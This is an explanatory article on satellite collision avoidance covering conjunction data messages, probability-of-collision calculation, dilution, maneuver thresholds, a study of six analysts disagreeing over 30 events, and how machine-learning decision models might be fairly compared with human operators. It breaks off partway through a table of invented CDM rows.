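# Machine-learning decisions in satellite collision avoidance: how they compare with human operators, and who is responsible for them

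## How a close approach becomes a decision to maneuver

Satellite collision avoidance means predicting when a satellite will pass dangerously close to another object in orbit and, if the risk is high enough, moving the satellite beforehand. The other object may be a working satellite, a dead one, a spent rocket stage or a piece of debris. Specialists call the predicted close approach a conjunction. In low Earth orbit, the region below about 2,000 km where most satellites fly, the two objects usually meet at more than 10 km per second, and anything wider than about 10 cm will probably destroy a satellite it hits. The first collision between two satellites happened in 2009, between a working Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian Cosmos satellite. It produced more than 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, according to Stardust-R's *Advanced Machine Learning and Computational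 Techniques for Space Traffic Management*, teaching material from a European research network.

That collision and a few other break-ups persuaded most operators to make avoidance maneuvers routine, according to *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020). Many organizations leave the decision to maneuver to an on-call analyst, while some have written fixed rules into software. Researchers are also training machine-learning models, whose decision rules come from past data rather than a programmer, to do part or all of the job. Whether a model can do it as well as a person, and who is responsible for the result, depend a good deal on what the job involves.

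### From the catalog to the first warning

NASA (2026), whose handbook of best practices covers the whole process, divides it into screening, risk assessment and mitigation.

Screening starts with a catalog of orbiting objects. The US Space Force's 18th and 19th Space Defense Squadrons maintain the main one, using radars and telescopes that can track objects down to roughly 10 cm across. The 19th checks active satellites against it one to three times a day. Operators send in an ephemeris, a table of their satellite's expected positions over the next seven days that accounts for any planned maneuvers. Software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along that path and reports every object that enters it.

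The volume screened around a satellite is far larger than the region in which another object would pose a real danger. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) reviewed records from 2017 and 2018 for twelve NASA spacecraft flying at about 700 km. The screening volume measured half a kilometer vertically and 17 and 20 km in the other two directions, and about 11,000 conjunctions fell within it. For the great majority, the calculated probability of a collision was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

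The second step, risk assessment, sorts out the rest, and the squadrons do not do it. The Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) team at the Goddard Space Flight Center does it for NASA's robotic missions, and the Space Debris Office does it for the European Space Agency (ESA). A company must do the work itself or hire someone.

Suppose a screening predicts that a fragment of an old rocket will pass near an Earth-observation satellite in seven days. The operator receives a conjunction data message (CDM) with details of the predicted encounter. New tracking and screenings then produce updated messages, typically three a day. Uriot and colleagues counted an average of 13 messages per event in ESA's records from 2015 to 2019. High-risk events can have fewer; in *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence*, Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith report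 an average of fewer than seven. Predictions in low orbit are useful only up to about seven days ahead, because nobody can forecast well how much drag from the thin upper atmosphere will shift objects. Occasionally the first warning arrives less than eight hours before the encounter, usually because a solar storm has expanded the atmosphere.

ESA gives a close approach little attention until its collision probability passes a notification threshold, typically a tenth of the level that would justify a maneuver. If the probability comes near the maneuver level, the Space Debris Office alerts the satellite's control team a few days before the encounter and meets with the flight dynamics and mission operations staff. Staff then work on a possible maneuver, though they will probably never carry it out.

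### What a conjunction data message contains

Before 2013, operators had no common way to receive such warnings (ESA, 2013). That year the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, a standards body run by the world's space agencies, released the CDM format, which both people and computers can read. The US Department of Commerce is developing a civilian traffic service, TraCSS, that also uses the format. The Office of Space Commerce's *Conjunction Data Message (CDM) Specification for Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS)* (2025) lists each field with sample values.

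A message opens with the time of closest approach (TCA), when the two objects are predicted to be nearest. It then gives the miss distance, which is the distance between their centers at TCA, and their relative speed. Next, it splits the miss distance into three directions centered on the operator's own satellite. Radial is straight up, away from the Earth. Transverse, more often called along-track, is roughly the satellite's direction of flight. Normal is sideways, out of the plane of the orbit. In the sample values, the other object will be 57 m below the satellite, 264 m behind it and 260 m to one side.

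None of those numbers is exact, and the covariance gives the size of the error. It is a six-by-six table for each object, covering three components of position and three of velocity. The diagonal entries are variances, the squares of the standard deviations. The off-diagonal entries show how errors are correlated, for instance whether an object that is higher than predicted also tends to be further behind. Together, the position entries describe a stretched ellipsoid of possible positions around the predicted one. The sample covariance has standard deviations of about 5 m radially, 33 m along-track and 9 m sideways. The ellipsoid is nearly always longest along-track, because an object's path is easier to determine than the time it will reach a given point on that path. At orbital speed, a timing error of a hundredth of a second is a position error of about 75 m.

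Both objects have a covariance, but the operator controls only one of the objects. In most conjunctions the other object's uncertainty dominates, and the operator's satellite has the larger covariance in only 5% of cases, according to an earlier edition of the handbook (NASA, 2023). Knowing the satellite's position precisely therefore does not help much if the other object is poorly tracked.

The message also lists the objects' sizes, whether each can maneuver, how recently sensors observed them, and how many observations were used to calculate each orbit. An analyst uses the tracking entries to judge whether the other entries can be trusted. For example, if the forecast covers a longer period than the tracking data it is based on, NASA's handbook treats the data under most conditions as too weak to act on. The message also gives the probability of collision, which most people look at first.

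### How to calculate the probability of collision

The standard method dates from the Space Shuttle program and is described in NASA's *Appendix N. Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024). Software subtracts one predicted position from the other to get the miss vector. It adds the two covariances into a joint covariance, which describes the uncertainty in one object's position relative to the other. It then encloses each object in a sphere and adds the two radii to get the combined object radius, or hard-body radius. An approach counts as a collision if the centers come closer than this distance.

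At 10 km per second the encounter is over in a fraction of a second. The two paths are practically straight for that long and the covariances hardly change, so the direction of relative motion drops out. What remains is a flat picture on the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity: a circle with the combined radius R, a point some distance away, and an oval cloud of probability around the point. The probability of collision (Pc) is the share of the cloud that lies inside the circle. With the axes lined up with the cloud, and σx and σy as its standard deviations, Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model for a CDM-Based Conjunction Analysis Framework*, write it in this form:

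Pc = 1/(2πσxσy) · ∬ exp(−½[(u/σx)² + (v/σy)²]) du dv

Here u and v run over the circle of radius R, whose center lies at the miss (x, y). (The paper centers the coordinates on the circle instead, which comes to the same thing.) When the circle is small compared with the cloud, the density is nearly the same all over it. The integral is then roughly the density at the miss point times the circle's area, πR², and the π cancels:

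Pc ≈ R²/(2σxσy) · exp(−½[(x/σx)² + (y/σy)²])

The first factor shrinks as the cloud spreads out, because a thinner cloud puts less probability into any given circle. The second shrinks as the miss distance grows relative to the uncertainty. For a given miss distance, greater uncertainty therefore lowers the first factor and raises the second, which causes most of the difficulty in deciding whether to maneuver.

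In the rocket fragment example, suppose the combined radius is 10 m and the predicted miss distance is 100 m along one axis and 500 m along the other. Suppose also that this prediction stays the same from one message to the next while tracking improves.

| Uncertainty on the two axes | R²/(2σxσy) | Exponential factor | Pc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m and 10,000 m | 0.000005 | 0.99 | about 5 in a million |
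| 100 m and 1,000 m | 0.0005 | 0.54 | about 2.7 in 10,000 |
| 30 m and 300 m | 0.0056 | 0.00096 | about 5 in a million |

(The full integral gives about 6 in a million in the last row, where the density varies noticeably across the circle.)

The probability rises more than fiftyfold and then falls back to where it began, although the predicted miss has not moved by a meter.

Even the standard method can give different results. The military's CDMs often report the probability for a square drawn around the circle, because it is quicker to compute. For small objects, that probability is about 27% higher, which is enough to raise an event from 0.8 in 10,000 to just over a limit of 1 in 10,000. NASA and the Defense Department also use different data, so they can get different values for the same approach without either being wrong, as Newman (2025) explains in *Excursus on Calculation Differences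 for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*.

### Dilution, and why new tracking can reverse a decision

The first and last rows of the table show the same probability for different reasons. In the last row, the analyst knows where both objects will be to within a few hundred meters at worst, and the miss distance is more than three standard deviations on the tighter axis, so the fragment will very probably pass clear. In the first row, the analyst barely knows where the fragment will be. The probability is low only because the fragment could be almost anywhere in a cloud kilometers long, and a 10 m circle covers very little of that cloud. This effect is called dilution, and better tracking could raise the probability.

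Hejduk and colleagues explain a low collision probability by comparing the two objects to cars in a large parking lot. If someone reports that the cars are at opposite ends, they are surely not side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the lot, they are probably not side by side either, but only because few pairs of cars are.

To calculate how high a diluted event's Pc might rise with better data, one can shrink the cloud, keeping its proportions, until the Pc peaks. The fragment's Pc peaks at about 2.9 in 10,000, when the uncertainties are about 79 m and 790 m. TraCSS messages will include this maximum probability and a flag that marks the event as diluted or "robust".

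A conjunction tends to move down the table as its TCA approaches. Forecasts get shorter and tracking accumulates, so the position uncertainty shrinks, and the calculated collision probability rises to a peak before it falls. The middle row gives an operator a reason to maneuver, but that reason may be gone a day later. Real events follow this pattern less neatly because new tracking also shifts the predicted miss distance. If the last message had put the fragment at 30 m and 150 m instead of 100 m and 500 m, the same tighter uncertainties would have given a collision probability of about 3 in 1,000, and the operator would have had an emergency.

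Solar activity can also change the collision risk late in the planning period. Mashiku and colleagues describe a satellite whose conjunction appeared on the second day of monitoring and seemed to have resolved by the third. A burst of solar activity on the fifth day disturbed the orbits, and the conjunction reappeared with one day left for planning.

Researchers disagree about what to do when the probability is low but diluted. Some think that dilution largely disqualifies Pc as a guide. CARA's position, which Hejduk and colleagues defend, is to treat a diluted value like any other and to leave the satellite alone unless the evidence positively supports a maneuver. They point out that about 95% of the debris large enough to end a mission is too small to track, so operators already accept most of the collision risk by launching. They also counted how many events in their records would call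 for action under more cautious rules. At two days before TCA, 48 events had a Pc above 1 in 10,000, and 95 exceeded that threshold when the maximum probability was used instead. A stricter rule, which requires the combined object to lie outside the region holding 95% of the probability, would have led to 364 maneuvers. Their argument is about workload and consistency, and it seems sound on those terms. It does not show that any particular diluted event is safe, and they acknowledge this by listing the outcome as "No Conclusion" when a diluted value falls below the threshold.

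### The threshold and the last moment to act

NASA recommends a maneuver when the Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000, and the handbook describes broad agreement on that threshold across the field. CARA starts paying attention when the Pc exceeds 1 in 10 million, according to NASA's *Step 2*, a public page on risk assessment. ESA's missions in low orbit use thresholds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on the satellite and on how much risk the agency wants to remove. SpaceX moves its Starlink satellites at a much lower threshold.

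The 1-in-10,000 threshold is a convention that nobody derived from the physics. Ten thousand events at that threshold may not produce one collision in the long run. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, warns that adding up collision probabilities (Pc) may not give the true frequency of collisions.

The decision depends on the Pc at the maneuver commitment point, the last moment when the operator can decide and still have time to maneuver. For NASA's satellites this is typically about two days before TCA, though decisions can come as late as several hours before. In that time, the operator has to design a maneuver, and NASA advises one that cuts the probability by a factor of about 30, to roughly 3 in a million. The new path must then be screened, because avoiding one object can put the satellite in the way of another. The military runs screenings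 every eight hours, and a file that just misses one may wait up to 16 hours for its result. The team then has to prepare the commands and send them to the satellite. Operators of satellites with electric propulsion have to decide earlier, because the weak thrusters need longer to change the orbit.

Within those limits, the operator can act early or late. An early maneuver can be small because a slight change of speed has days to build up into a safe distance. A late maneuver has to be larger for the same effect, but the risk may fall in the meantime and make it unnecessary. Hejduk and colleagues found 59 events with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 at three days before TCA, 48 at two days, the usual decision point, and 33 at one day. At least 15 of the 48 events had therefore dropped below that threshold a day later, and possibly more, since new events could have joined the 33. According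 to NASA's handbook, there is "no clear rubric" for choosing when to maneuver, and staffing or the disruption from a large maneuver often determines the choice.

### What each kind of mistake costs

A needless maneuver uses fuel, and fuel usually limits how long a satellite can work. The satellite may also have to turn to aim its thrusters and switch off its instruments, so customers or scientists lose data until it returns to its proper orbit. Thrusters occasionally stick, and a maneuver that fails partway may leave the satellite at greater risk than before. If the other object is an active satellite, its operator may also be planning a maneuver, and two maneuvers that are each sensible alone can together cause a collision that would not have happened if neither satellite had moved. NASA therefore tells operators to contact each other and agree on who moves.

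An operator who fails to prevent a collision loses the satellite and can endanger others. When two heavy objects collide at orbital speed, both can break up completely, producing several thousand pieces larger than 5 cm, according to NASA's model. Those pieces threaten every other satellite that crosses the same altitudes, including those whose operators had no part in the decision. A small fragment that only craters a large satellite produces far less debris, and NASA suggests that operators with more alarms than they can handle relax their threshold tenfold for such cases.

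Uriot and colleagues call missed events far more disastrous than false alarms, while Hejduk and colleagues start from a presumption against maneuvering. The usual threshold, a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, is consistent with both positions. If a maneuver removes nearly all of the risk, this threshold makes sense when a collision is about 10,000 times as bad as a maneuver. An operator who follows it accepts that nearly every maneuver will turn out to have been unnecessary. How much worse a collision is than a maneuver will differ between a cheap satellite with plenty of fuel and an aging observatory with almost none, which is a good reason for their thresholds to differ too.

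### Which steps software already does

Software performs most of the steps described so far. It screens the catalog, writes and distributes the messages, and computes the Pc in under a thousandth of a second. It can also compare the result with a threshold and alert an analyst, search for a maneuver that lowers the risk, and test the new path against other objects. Hardly anyone objects to automating these tasks, each of which has an answer that a second program can check.

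According to NASA's handbook, some constellations now plan and carry out maneuvers with little or no human intervention, sometimes on board the satellite. Under the handbook's guidance, which mainly addresses coordination, operators should announce automated maneuvers early enough for screening and must be able to pause or abort them from the ground.

People disagree about how far to automate the go/no-go decision, which is whether to carry out the maneuver at all. A program can apply the threshold, but this works only if the inputs are good, and analysts spend much of their effort checking them: whether the covariance is realistic, whether solar activity is about to change the atmosphere, and whether another radar pass will come in time. Tok and colleagues, who work with Turkey's space research institute, describe the probability as one indicator that the operator weighs together with the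 geometry, the uncertainty and the limits on operations. Hejduk and colleagues call the choice of how much risk to bear a human decision that involves as many non-technical factors as technical ones. Experienced analysts do not always make it the same way.

The outcome is weak evidence of who was right. In the middle row of the table, Pc is nearly three times the usual threshold, yet the fragment would miss in more than 99.9% of cases even without a maneuver. There would almost certainly be no collision whether an analyst dismissed the event or ordered the maneuver.

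## What it means to decide as well as an operator

A program could match a human operator in three senses. It could make the same decisions as one particular analyst, make the decisions that a group of analysts would agree on, or get better results, meaning fewer collisions for the same number of maneuvers or fewer maneuvers for the same risk. A program can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a program that perfectly copies an analyst who maneuvers too often will waste as much fuel as the analyst does.

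Agreement with analysts is the easiest to measure, because researchers only have to ask them. In *AI for Satellite Collision Avoidance*, Ravi, Zollo and Fiedler (2023) had analysts at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) mark 200 events, all with a collision probability close to 1 in 10,000, as go or no-go, and trained models on the answers. A model that learned those answers perfectly would decide like DLR's analysts, but it would decide like competent analysts in general only if those elsewhere would have given much the same answers.

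### Six analysts and thirty events

A later study from the same group suggests that they probably would not. In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues (2025) gave the same 30 events to six analysts from five organizations: DLR, ESA, the Korea Aerospace Research Institute (KARI), the Spanish company GMV and the American satellite operator HawkEye 360.

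The events came from the test data of the ESA competition that Uriot and colleagues ran in 2019. Ravi and colleagues made these events more dangerous by changing the combined object radius, which raised the Pc, and by moving every message 0.6 days closer to TCA. Most events then had a final Pc near 1 in 10,000. The researchers wanted cases that seem to need a person, so they looked for values near a threshold and for unusual trends.

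Each analyst received the full messages and a summary of the main quantities. They had to assume that the other object could not maneuver and that they could not combine an avoidance maneuver with one already scheduled. They also had to base their decision on the last message supplied, at least 1.5 days before TCA, so nobody could wait for another radar pass. For every event they recorded their decision, how easy it was to make, how critical the event seemed, and their reasons. The table gives the number of go decisions and the main reasons on each side.

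| Analyst | Go decisions (of 30) | Reasons to maneuver | Reasons to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Pc rises suddenly or steadily, even below the threshold | Pc stays low with no upward trend; TCA is still far off |
| 2 | 9 | Miss distance near or below 100 m; worrying Pc trend | Large radial separation despite a high Pc; large covariance; inconsistent miss distances |
| 3 | 14 | High Pc with a small radial separation | Unreliable uncertainties; stable separations, even when a threshold is crossed |
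| 4 | 11 | Small, stable radial separation; Pc could rise with better tracking | Covariance evolves steadily |
| 5 | 5 | High Pc with a small separation and modest uncertainty; Pc could rise with better tracking | Pc stable below the threshold; heavy dilution, which makes the maneuver expensive |
| 6 | 1 | Pc above 1 in 1,000; miss distance below 100 m | Everything else |

Analysts 5 and 6 agreed most often, on 87% of the events. Analysts 4 and 5 agreed on 80%, Analysts 1 and 5 on 40%, Analysts 1 and 6 also on 40%, and Analysts 3 and 4 on only 37%.

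Percentages like these overstate agreement between analysts who rarely maneuver. Analysts 5 and 6 chose no-go so often that they would have agreed on about 81% of the events if each had assigned their go decisions to events at random. Analysts 3 and 4 would have agreed on about 51% by chance and actually agreed on fewer, but 30 events are too few to conclude that they tend to make opposite decisions. A program that always chose no-go, without reading any messages, would have agreed with Analyst 6 on 97% of the events and with the six analysts on 68% on average. A report that a model agrees with analysts most of the time should include this kind of baseline.

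One can also work out from the counts and percentages how many go decisions two analysts shared. Analysts 3 and 4 made 25 go decisions between them, but only three events received a go from both. Analyst 6 chose to maneuver for only one event, and Analyst 1, who maneuvered most often, chose not to maneuver for it. No event therefore received a go from all six analysts, so the three events on which they were unanimous must all have been no-go.

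The analysts agreed more on simpler events. On the whole, they rated six of the 30 events as uncritical or easy, where "easy" meant they could apply a threshold to data that looked reliable. A clear majority agreed on five of those six, and they split three to three on the other, which they rated easy.

### Moving on a sudden rise, or waiting for stable data

The probability of collision (Pc) mattered to all six analysts, but Analysts 2 and 3 ranked miss distance above it. Analysts 1 and 6 ignored the encounter's geometry and the relative velocity. Analyst 5 also wanted to know how much the maneuver would need to change the satellite's speed, which determines how much fuel it uses.

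They differed most over what to do with unsettled data. Analyst 1 treated a sudden rise in Pc as a reason to move, even below the threshold. Analyst 2 treated a large covariance or an erratic miss distance as a reason to stay, and Analyst 3 said the same about uncertainties that looked unreliable. Both approaches are reasonable. Suppose the Pc for the rocket fragment jumps from 2 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000 between two messages while the covariance also shifts. The jump may be the start of the climb that a real threat produces as tracking improves, in which case an analyst who waits for the numbers to settle may miss the last chance to maneuver. Or it may come from one poor set of observations, and an analyst who responds to every jump will move for many events that the next message would have shown to be low-risk.

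Even a single analyst sometimes gave similar reasons for opposite decisions. Analyst 1 cited a Pc that was close to the threshold but unstable as a reason to maneuver, and a Pc that was close to the threshold with an unreliable trend as a reason not to. Some other feature of those events presumably determined the decisions, but it would be hard to write down as a rule.

The analysts also disagreed about dilution. Analysts 4 and 5 would move the satellite if better tracking could raise the Pc, contrary to CARA's practice. Analyst 5 made an exception for heavily diluted events, because clearing a very large region of uncertainty takes too much fuel.

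In a separate questionnaire, four of the analysts' five organizations nevertheless wanted an automated process as soon as possible, and the fifth thought one would be valuable later. Three believed the decision could be automated because it was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same answer. The other two thought a program might filter events or offer a second opinion. Respondents worried about unusual cases that nobody had planned for, aspects of maneuver planning that are hard to quantify, and coordination with other operators, which people still do by hand. Some expected human supervision to remain necessary for the foreseeable future because a mistake could have such serious consequences.

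The survey results cast some doubt on the belief that the decision is deterministic. Each organization may well follow a fixed procedure, but if so, the procedures differ. Software could reproduce any of them, and Ravi and colleagues wrote rules that matched each analyst's 30 answers. But a developer would first have to choose whose procedure to automate.

### Combining the answers into one

One way to avoid that choice is to train or test a model on the combined judgment of a group. A simple majority vote would count a hesitant answer as much as a confident one, so Ravi and colleagues used Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from several sources. Unlike ordinary probability, it lets a source leave part of its support uncommitted. Ravi and colleagues divided each analyst's one unit of support, called mass, between "go", "no-go" and "either" according to how critical the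 analyst found the event and how easy the decision was.

| Decision | Analyst's view of the event | Go | No-go | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Very critical, easy to decide | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Go | Very critical, hard to decide | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Go | Potentially critical | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| No-go | Potentially critical, easy to decide | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| No-go | Potentially critical, hard to decide | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
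| No-go | Maneuver not needed | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Nobody gets a full 1, because a single analyst with complete certainty would then override all the others.

To combine two analysts, multiply each of the first analyst's masses by each of the second's. If both point to go, or one points to go and the other to "either", the product counts toward go. No-go works the same way. If one points to go and the other to no-go, the product is a contradiction. The contradictions add up to a quantity K, the degree of conflict. The method discards them and divides everything else by 1 − K, so that the masses again add up to 1. Writing G for go, N for no-go and E for either:

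K = m₁(G)·m₂(N) + m₁(N)·m₂(G)

m(G) = [m₁(G)·m₂(G) + m₁(G)·m₂(E) + m₁(E)·m₂(G)] / (1 − K)

Suppose one analyst chooses "go" and rates the event very critical and easy to decide, while another chooses "no-go" and rates it potentially critical and hard to decide. The first analyst's masses are 0.95 for "go" and 0.05 for "either", and the second's are 0.75 for "no-go" and 0.25 for "either".

- Conflict: 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125, which leaves 0.2875.
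- Go: 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375, and 0.2375 / 0.2875 ≈ 0.83.
- No-go: 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, and 0.0375 / 0.2875 ≈ 0.13.
- Either: 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and 0.0125 / 0.2875 ≈ 0.04.

The combined result strongly favors the more confident analyst's view. It looks fairly decisive, even though the calculation discarded 71% of the mass as contradictory. A third analyst's masses can be combined with this result in the same way, and the order in which the analysts are combined doesn't affect the outcome.

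With all six analysts, the method produced two go decisions and 26 no-go decisions, and left two events evenly balanced. Ravi and colleagues then repeated the calculation without Analyst 6, whose Pc threshold was ten times the usual one, and got six go decisions and 24 no-go decisions. Excluding one analyst changed at least four of the 30 results.

The masses also favor no-go. When analysts disagree, the side whose "either" masses have the smaller product wins. An analyst who thinks a maneuver is unnecessary contributes 0.05, even if they also called the event risky and the decision hard. An analyst who wants to maneuver for a potentially critical event contributes 0.40. Three such analysts contribute 0.40³ = 0.064, so a single no-go outweighs all three, by about 0.55 to 0.42, and a fourth would be needed to reverse the result. The analysts did not choose these weights, and another reasonable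 set could have produced more go decisions.

Dempster's rule also treats its sources as independent. These six analysts all read the same messages, so if a misleading covariance led several of them to the same mistake, the rule would count that mistake as several separate pieces of evidence.

Ravi and colleagues suggest that the fused answers could serve as the "ground truth" for training a model, and they describe the approach as more robust and less biased than relying on one source. That description seems too generous, since the fused answer depends so much on who is in the group. Their other suggestion, to use the method to find events on which analysts disagree and then investigate why, is more convincing.

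### Is the disagreement error or a difference in risk tolerance?

Two analysts may give opposite answers because one misjudged the danger, or because both judged it correctly but differ over how much risk to accept. Stardust-R's teaching material treats differences in accepted risk as normal, even between missions of the same operator.

Risk tolerance varies widely across the industry. SpaceX (2026), in a report to the US communications regulator, gives its threshold for maneuvering as 3 in 10 million. Analyst 6 waited for 1 in 1,000, more than 3,000 times higher. Sources also disagree about which direction counts as cautious. Ravi and colleagues describe Analyst 6 as "highly conservative" for hardly ever maneuvering, whereas SpaceX calls its own threshold "very conservative" because it makes the company maneuver often.

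A small calculation shows how much risk tolerance alone can change the assessment of an analyst's decisions. It assumes that all 30 events had a Pc of 1 in 10,000 and that a maneuver removes the whole risk. Each analyst's score is the number of maneuvers plus the expected number of collisions in the events left alone, with each collision counted as a chosen number of maneuvers. A lower score is better.

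| A collision is as bad as | Analyst 1 (17 go, 13 no-go) | Analyst 6 (1 go, 29 no-go) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 maneuvers | 18.3 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 maneuvers | 30 | 30 |
| 3.3 million maneuvers | about 4,350 | about 9,670 |

The first row corresponds to Analyst 6's threshold and the last to SpaceX's. At the usual threshold the two analysts tie, and so would anyone else, even someone choosing at random. Ravi and colleagues chose real events that were close to the threshold, though not all exactly at it, and the decision matters least there on this way of counting. Heavy disagreement on such events is therefore less alarming than it first appears, and it is weak evidence of how often analysts disagree over ordinary ones.

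Differences in tolerance cannot explain all the disagreement, though. If two analysts ranked the events in the same order of danger and differed only in where they drew the line, the less tolerant one would maneuver for every event that the more tolerant one did. Analysts 4, 5 and 6 fit this pattern. The one event for which Analyst 6 would have maneuvered was among Analyst 5's five, and Analyst 4 would have maneuvered for all five. But Analyst 3 would have maneuvered for 11 events that Analyst 4 dismissed, and Analyst 4 for eight that Analyst 3 dismissed, so no choice of thresholds can reconcile their answers. The burden of a maneuver varies from event to event, which might account for some of the difference, but neither analyst mentioned it among the main reasons. More likely they read the same data differently, in which case at least one of them was often wrong about which events were more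 dangerous.

The survey cannot show how much of the disagreement was due to the individual analysts and how much to their employers. The six analysts came from five organizations, so only two shared an employer. The assumptions also left out the satellite's remaining fuel and its value, so each analyst may have pictured a satellite like the ones they work with.

Some human mistakes have nothing to do with policy. Goldberg and Waltz (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that satellite operations combine long stretches of passive monitoring with sudden emergencies, a pattern that produces errors in aviation and medicine. In their example, a tired senior analyst underestimated the seriousness of a late conjunction alert, but a junior colleague checked the trajectory and raised the alarm in time for a maneuver. The "operator" in that example is a team whose members catch each other's errors, so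 a model that only matched the senior analyst would decide less well than the team.

### Collisions are too rare to keep score

Disagreement matters more because real flights produce far too few outcomes to show who was right. If the calculated probabilities are correct, 10,000 events that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision would include about one collision on average, with a 37% chance of none. Hejduk and colleagues counted 48 events for twelve NASA spacecraft. At that rate, a fleet of the same size would need centuries to accumulate 10,000.

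Even far more data would not reliably show which of two good decision-makers is better. If an analyst and a model each judged a million such events, each would face about 100 that would end in a collision without a maneuver. If the analyst caught 90% of these and the model 95%, the analyst would miss ten and the model five, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

Successful maneuvers make the problem worse because once a satellite has moved, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed on its original path. Later tracking can show roughly where the other object passed, but a collision depends on a distance of perhaps ten meters, and tracking is seldom that precise. The records therefore usually can't show whether a maneuver saved the satellite or wasted fuel.

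There have been few collisions in orbit to learn from. The first verified collision between two objects in space came in 1996, when a piece of an Ariane rocket tore off part of a stabilizing boom on the French military satellite Cerise, according to *CERISE*, a page by the satellite's manufacturer, SSTL. Of the more than 290 break-ups in orbit by April 2017, fewer than ten involved collisions, including deliberate ones, according to eoPortal, an online directory of space missions. ESA's annual space environment report (2026) still finds that other kinds of break-up produce most debris. Collisions may become more common as orbits fill up. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell expects their number to grow with the square of the number of objects, according to a Live Science article on debris that damaged the Chinese satellite Yunhai 1-02.

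The worst accident so far also shows how misleading a single outcome can be. SOCRATES, a public warning service, issued 14 reports in the week before the Iridium and Cosmos satellites collided in 2009. CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009) gives predicted miss distances ranging from 117 m to 1.8 km, with a jump from 117 m to more than 1.2 km within a day. The last report predicted 584 m and ranked the approach 152nd among all those expected in the coming week. The Iridium constellation alone had more than 1,000 predicted approaches within 5 km that week. An analyst with only those reports would have had no good reason to pick out this approach, and CelesTrak concludes that the data made it impossible to do so. Someone who happened to order a maneuver would have saved the satellite by luck, and acting on similar warnings every time would have required maneuvers for dozens of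 harmless approaches.

Researchers face the same shortage when they build models. In one of NASA's data sets, Mashiku and colleagues had only 27 high-risk events out of 782. They lowered the Pc level that counted as high risk to get more examples, and they list the rarity of real collisions among the main obstacles to training a model to tell safe encounters from unsafe ones. Anyone comparing deciders by results therefore needs a substitute for collisions, such as simulated encounters in which the programmer knows how close the objects come.

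### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would start by giving everyone the same satellite, with stated fuel and remaining life and an agreed cost for a collision. This would largely remove the effect of differences in risk tolerance, so the remaining disagreement would better reflect differences in skill. Analysts could then judge the same events under their own organizations' policies, which would show how much of the original disagreement came from policy.

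People and software should also work under the same conditions. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes ways to compare AI with human abilities, a human baseline needs a large sample of people who get the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. The paper recommends a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, but that would make little sense here because trained specialists do this job. The five organizations in the survey employ only two to seven analysts each, so recruiting all of them would yield no more than about 30 people.

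A comparison can be unfair even when the model and the analysts work under identical conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites a distinction between performance, which is how well someone does on a given test, and competence, which is what they are capable of. At work, an analyst can ask for more tracking, call the other operator or have a colleague check the numbers. A questionnaire allows none of this, so it may understate how well the organization would decide. It would be best to run the comparison twice, once with only the messages, to compare judgment, and once with the analysts' normal tools and colleagues, to compare the model with what it would replace.

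Analysts should see some events twice, weeks apart and disguised so that they don't recognize the repeats. Ravi and colleagues point out that analysts may not always give the same answer to the same event, but their survey had no repeats to measure this. Analysts' consistency limits how well any model can predict their decisions. If an analyst repeats an earlier decision only 85% of the time, a model shouldn't be expected to do much better.

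The test also needs more events. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for the statistical uncertainty of human results and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Tests of collision-avoidance decisions can easily report both. With 30 events, an observed agreement of 37% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 54%. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either way would take nearly 400 events. These should include routine conjunctions, borderline ones and messages with faulty data, with separate results for each, because routine events are so numerous and easy that combined results would hide failures on the rest.

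Finally, people and software both have to judge events with known answers. Ravi and colleagues tested their neural network mainly on simulated encounters, where they knew how close the objects would come, but no analyst judged those encounters. The six analysts judged the 30 adapted events, for which nobody knows the right answer, so comparing their answers with the network's measures only agreement. Judging a few hundred of the simulated encounters would have been tedious for the analysts, but it would have shown how often they and the network were each right.

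## What a model can learn from conjunction data messages

To judge conjunctions, a machine-learning model needs many past examples, each labeled with the answer it should learn to reproduce. The examples are fairly easy to prepare because all CDMs share one format, but labeling them is harder because nobody can look up whether a real satellite needed to move.

### Turning messages into rows

Researchers usually give each message one row in a table, and all rows about the same close approach share an event number. ESA's *Collision Avoidance Challenge* (2019) lists the 103 columns in the largest public collection, which comes from the agency's competition that year. The columns cover the encounter's geometry, both covariances, the tracking history, and several measures of solar activity. Every column is numeric except the one for the other object's type.

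Here is a short invented event for the rocket fragment:

| Days to TCA | Miss distance | Fragment's along-track uncertainty | Fragment's radar cross-section | Pc, in a million | log₁₀ Pc | Trend in log₁₀ Pc, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 1,800 m | 16,000 m | missing | 2 | −5.70 | none yet |
| 5.7 | 2,300 m | 12,900 m | missing | 3 | −5.52 | +0.44 |
| 4.2 | 900 m | 7,000 m | 0.03 m² | 10 | −5.00 | +0.36 |
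| 3.9 | 700 m | 5,000 m | 0.03 m² | 20 | −4.70 | +0.42 |
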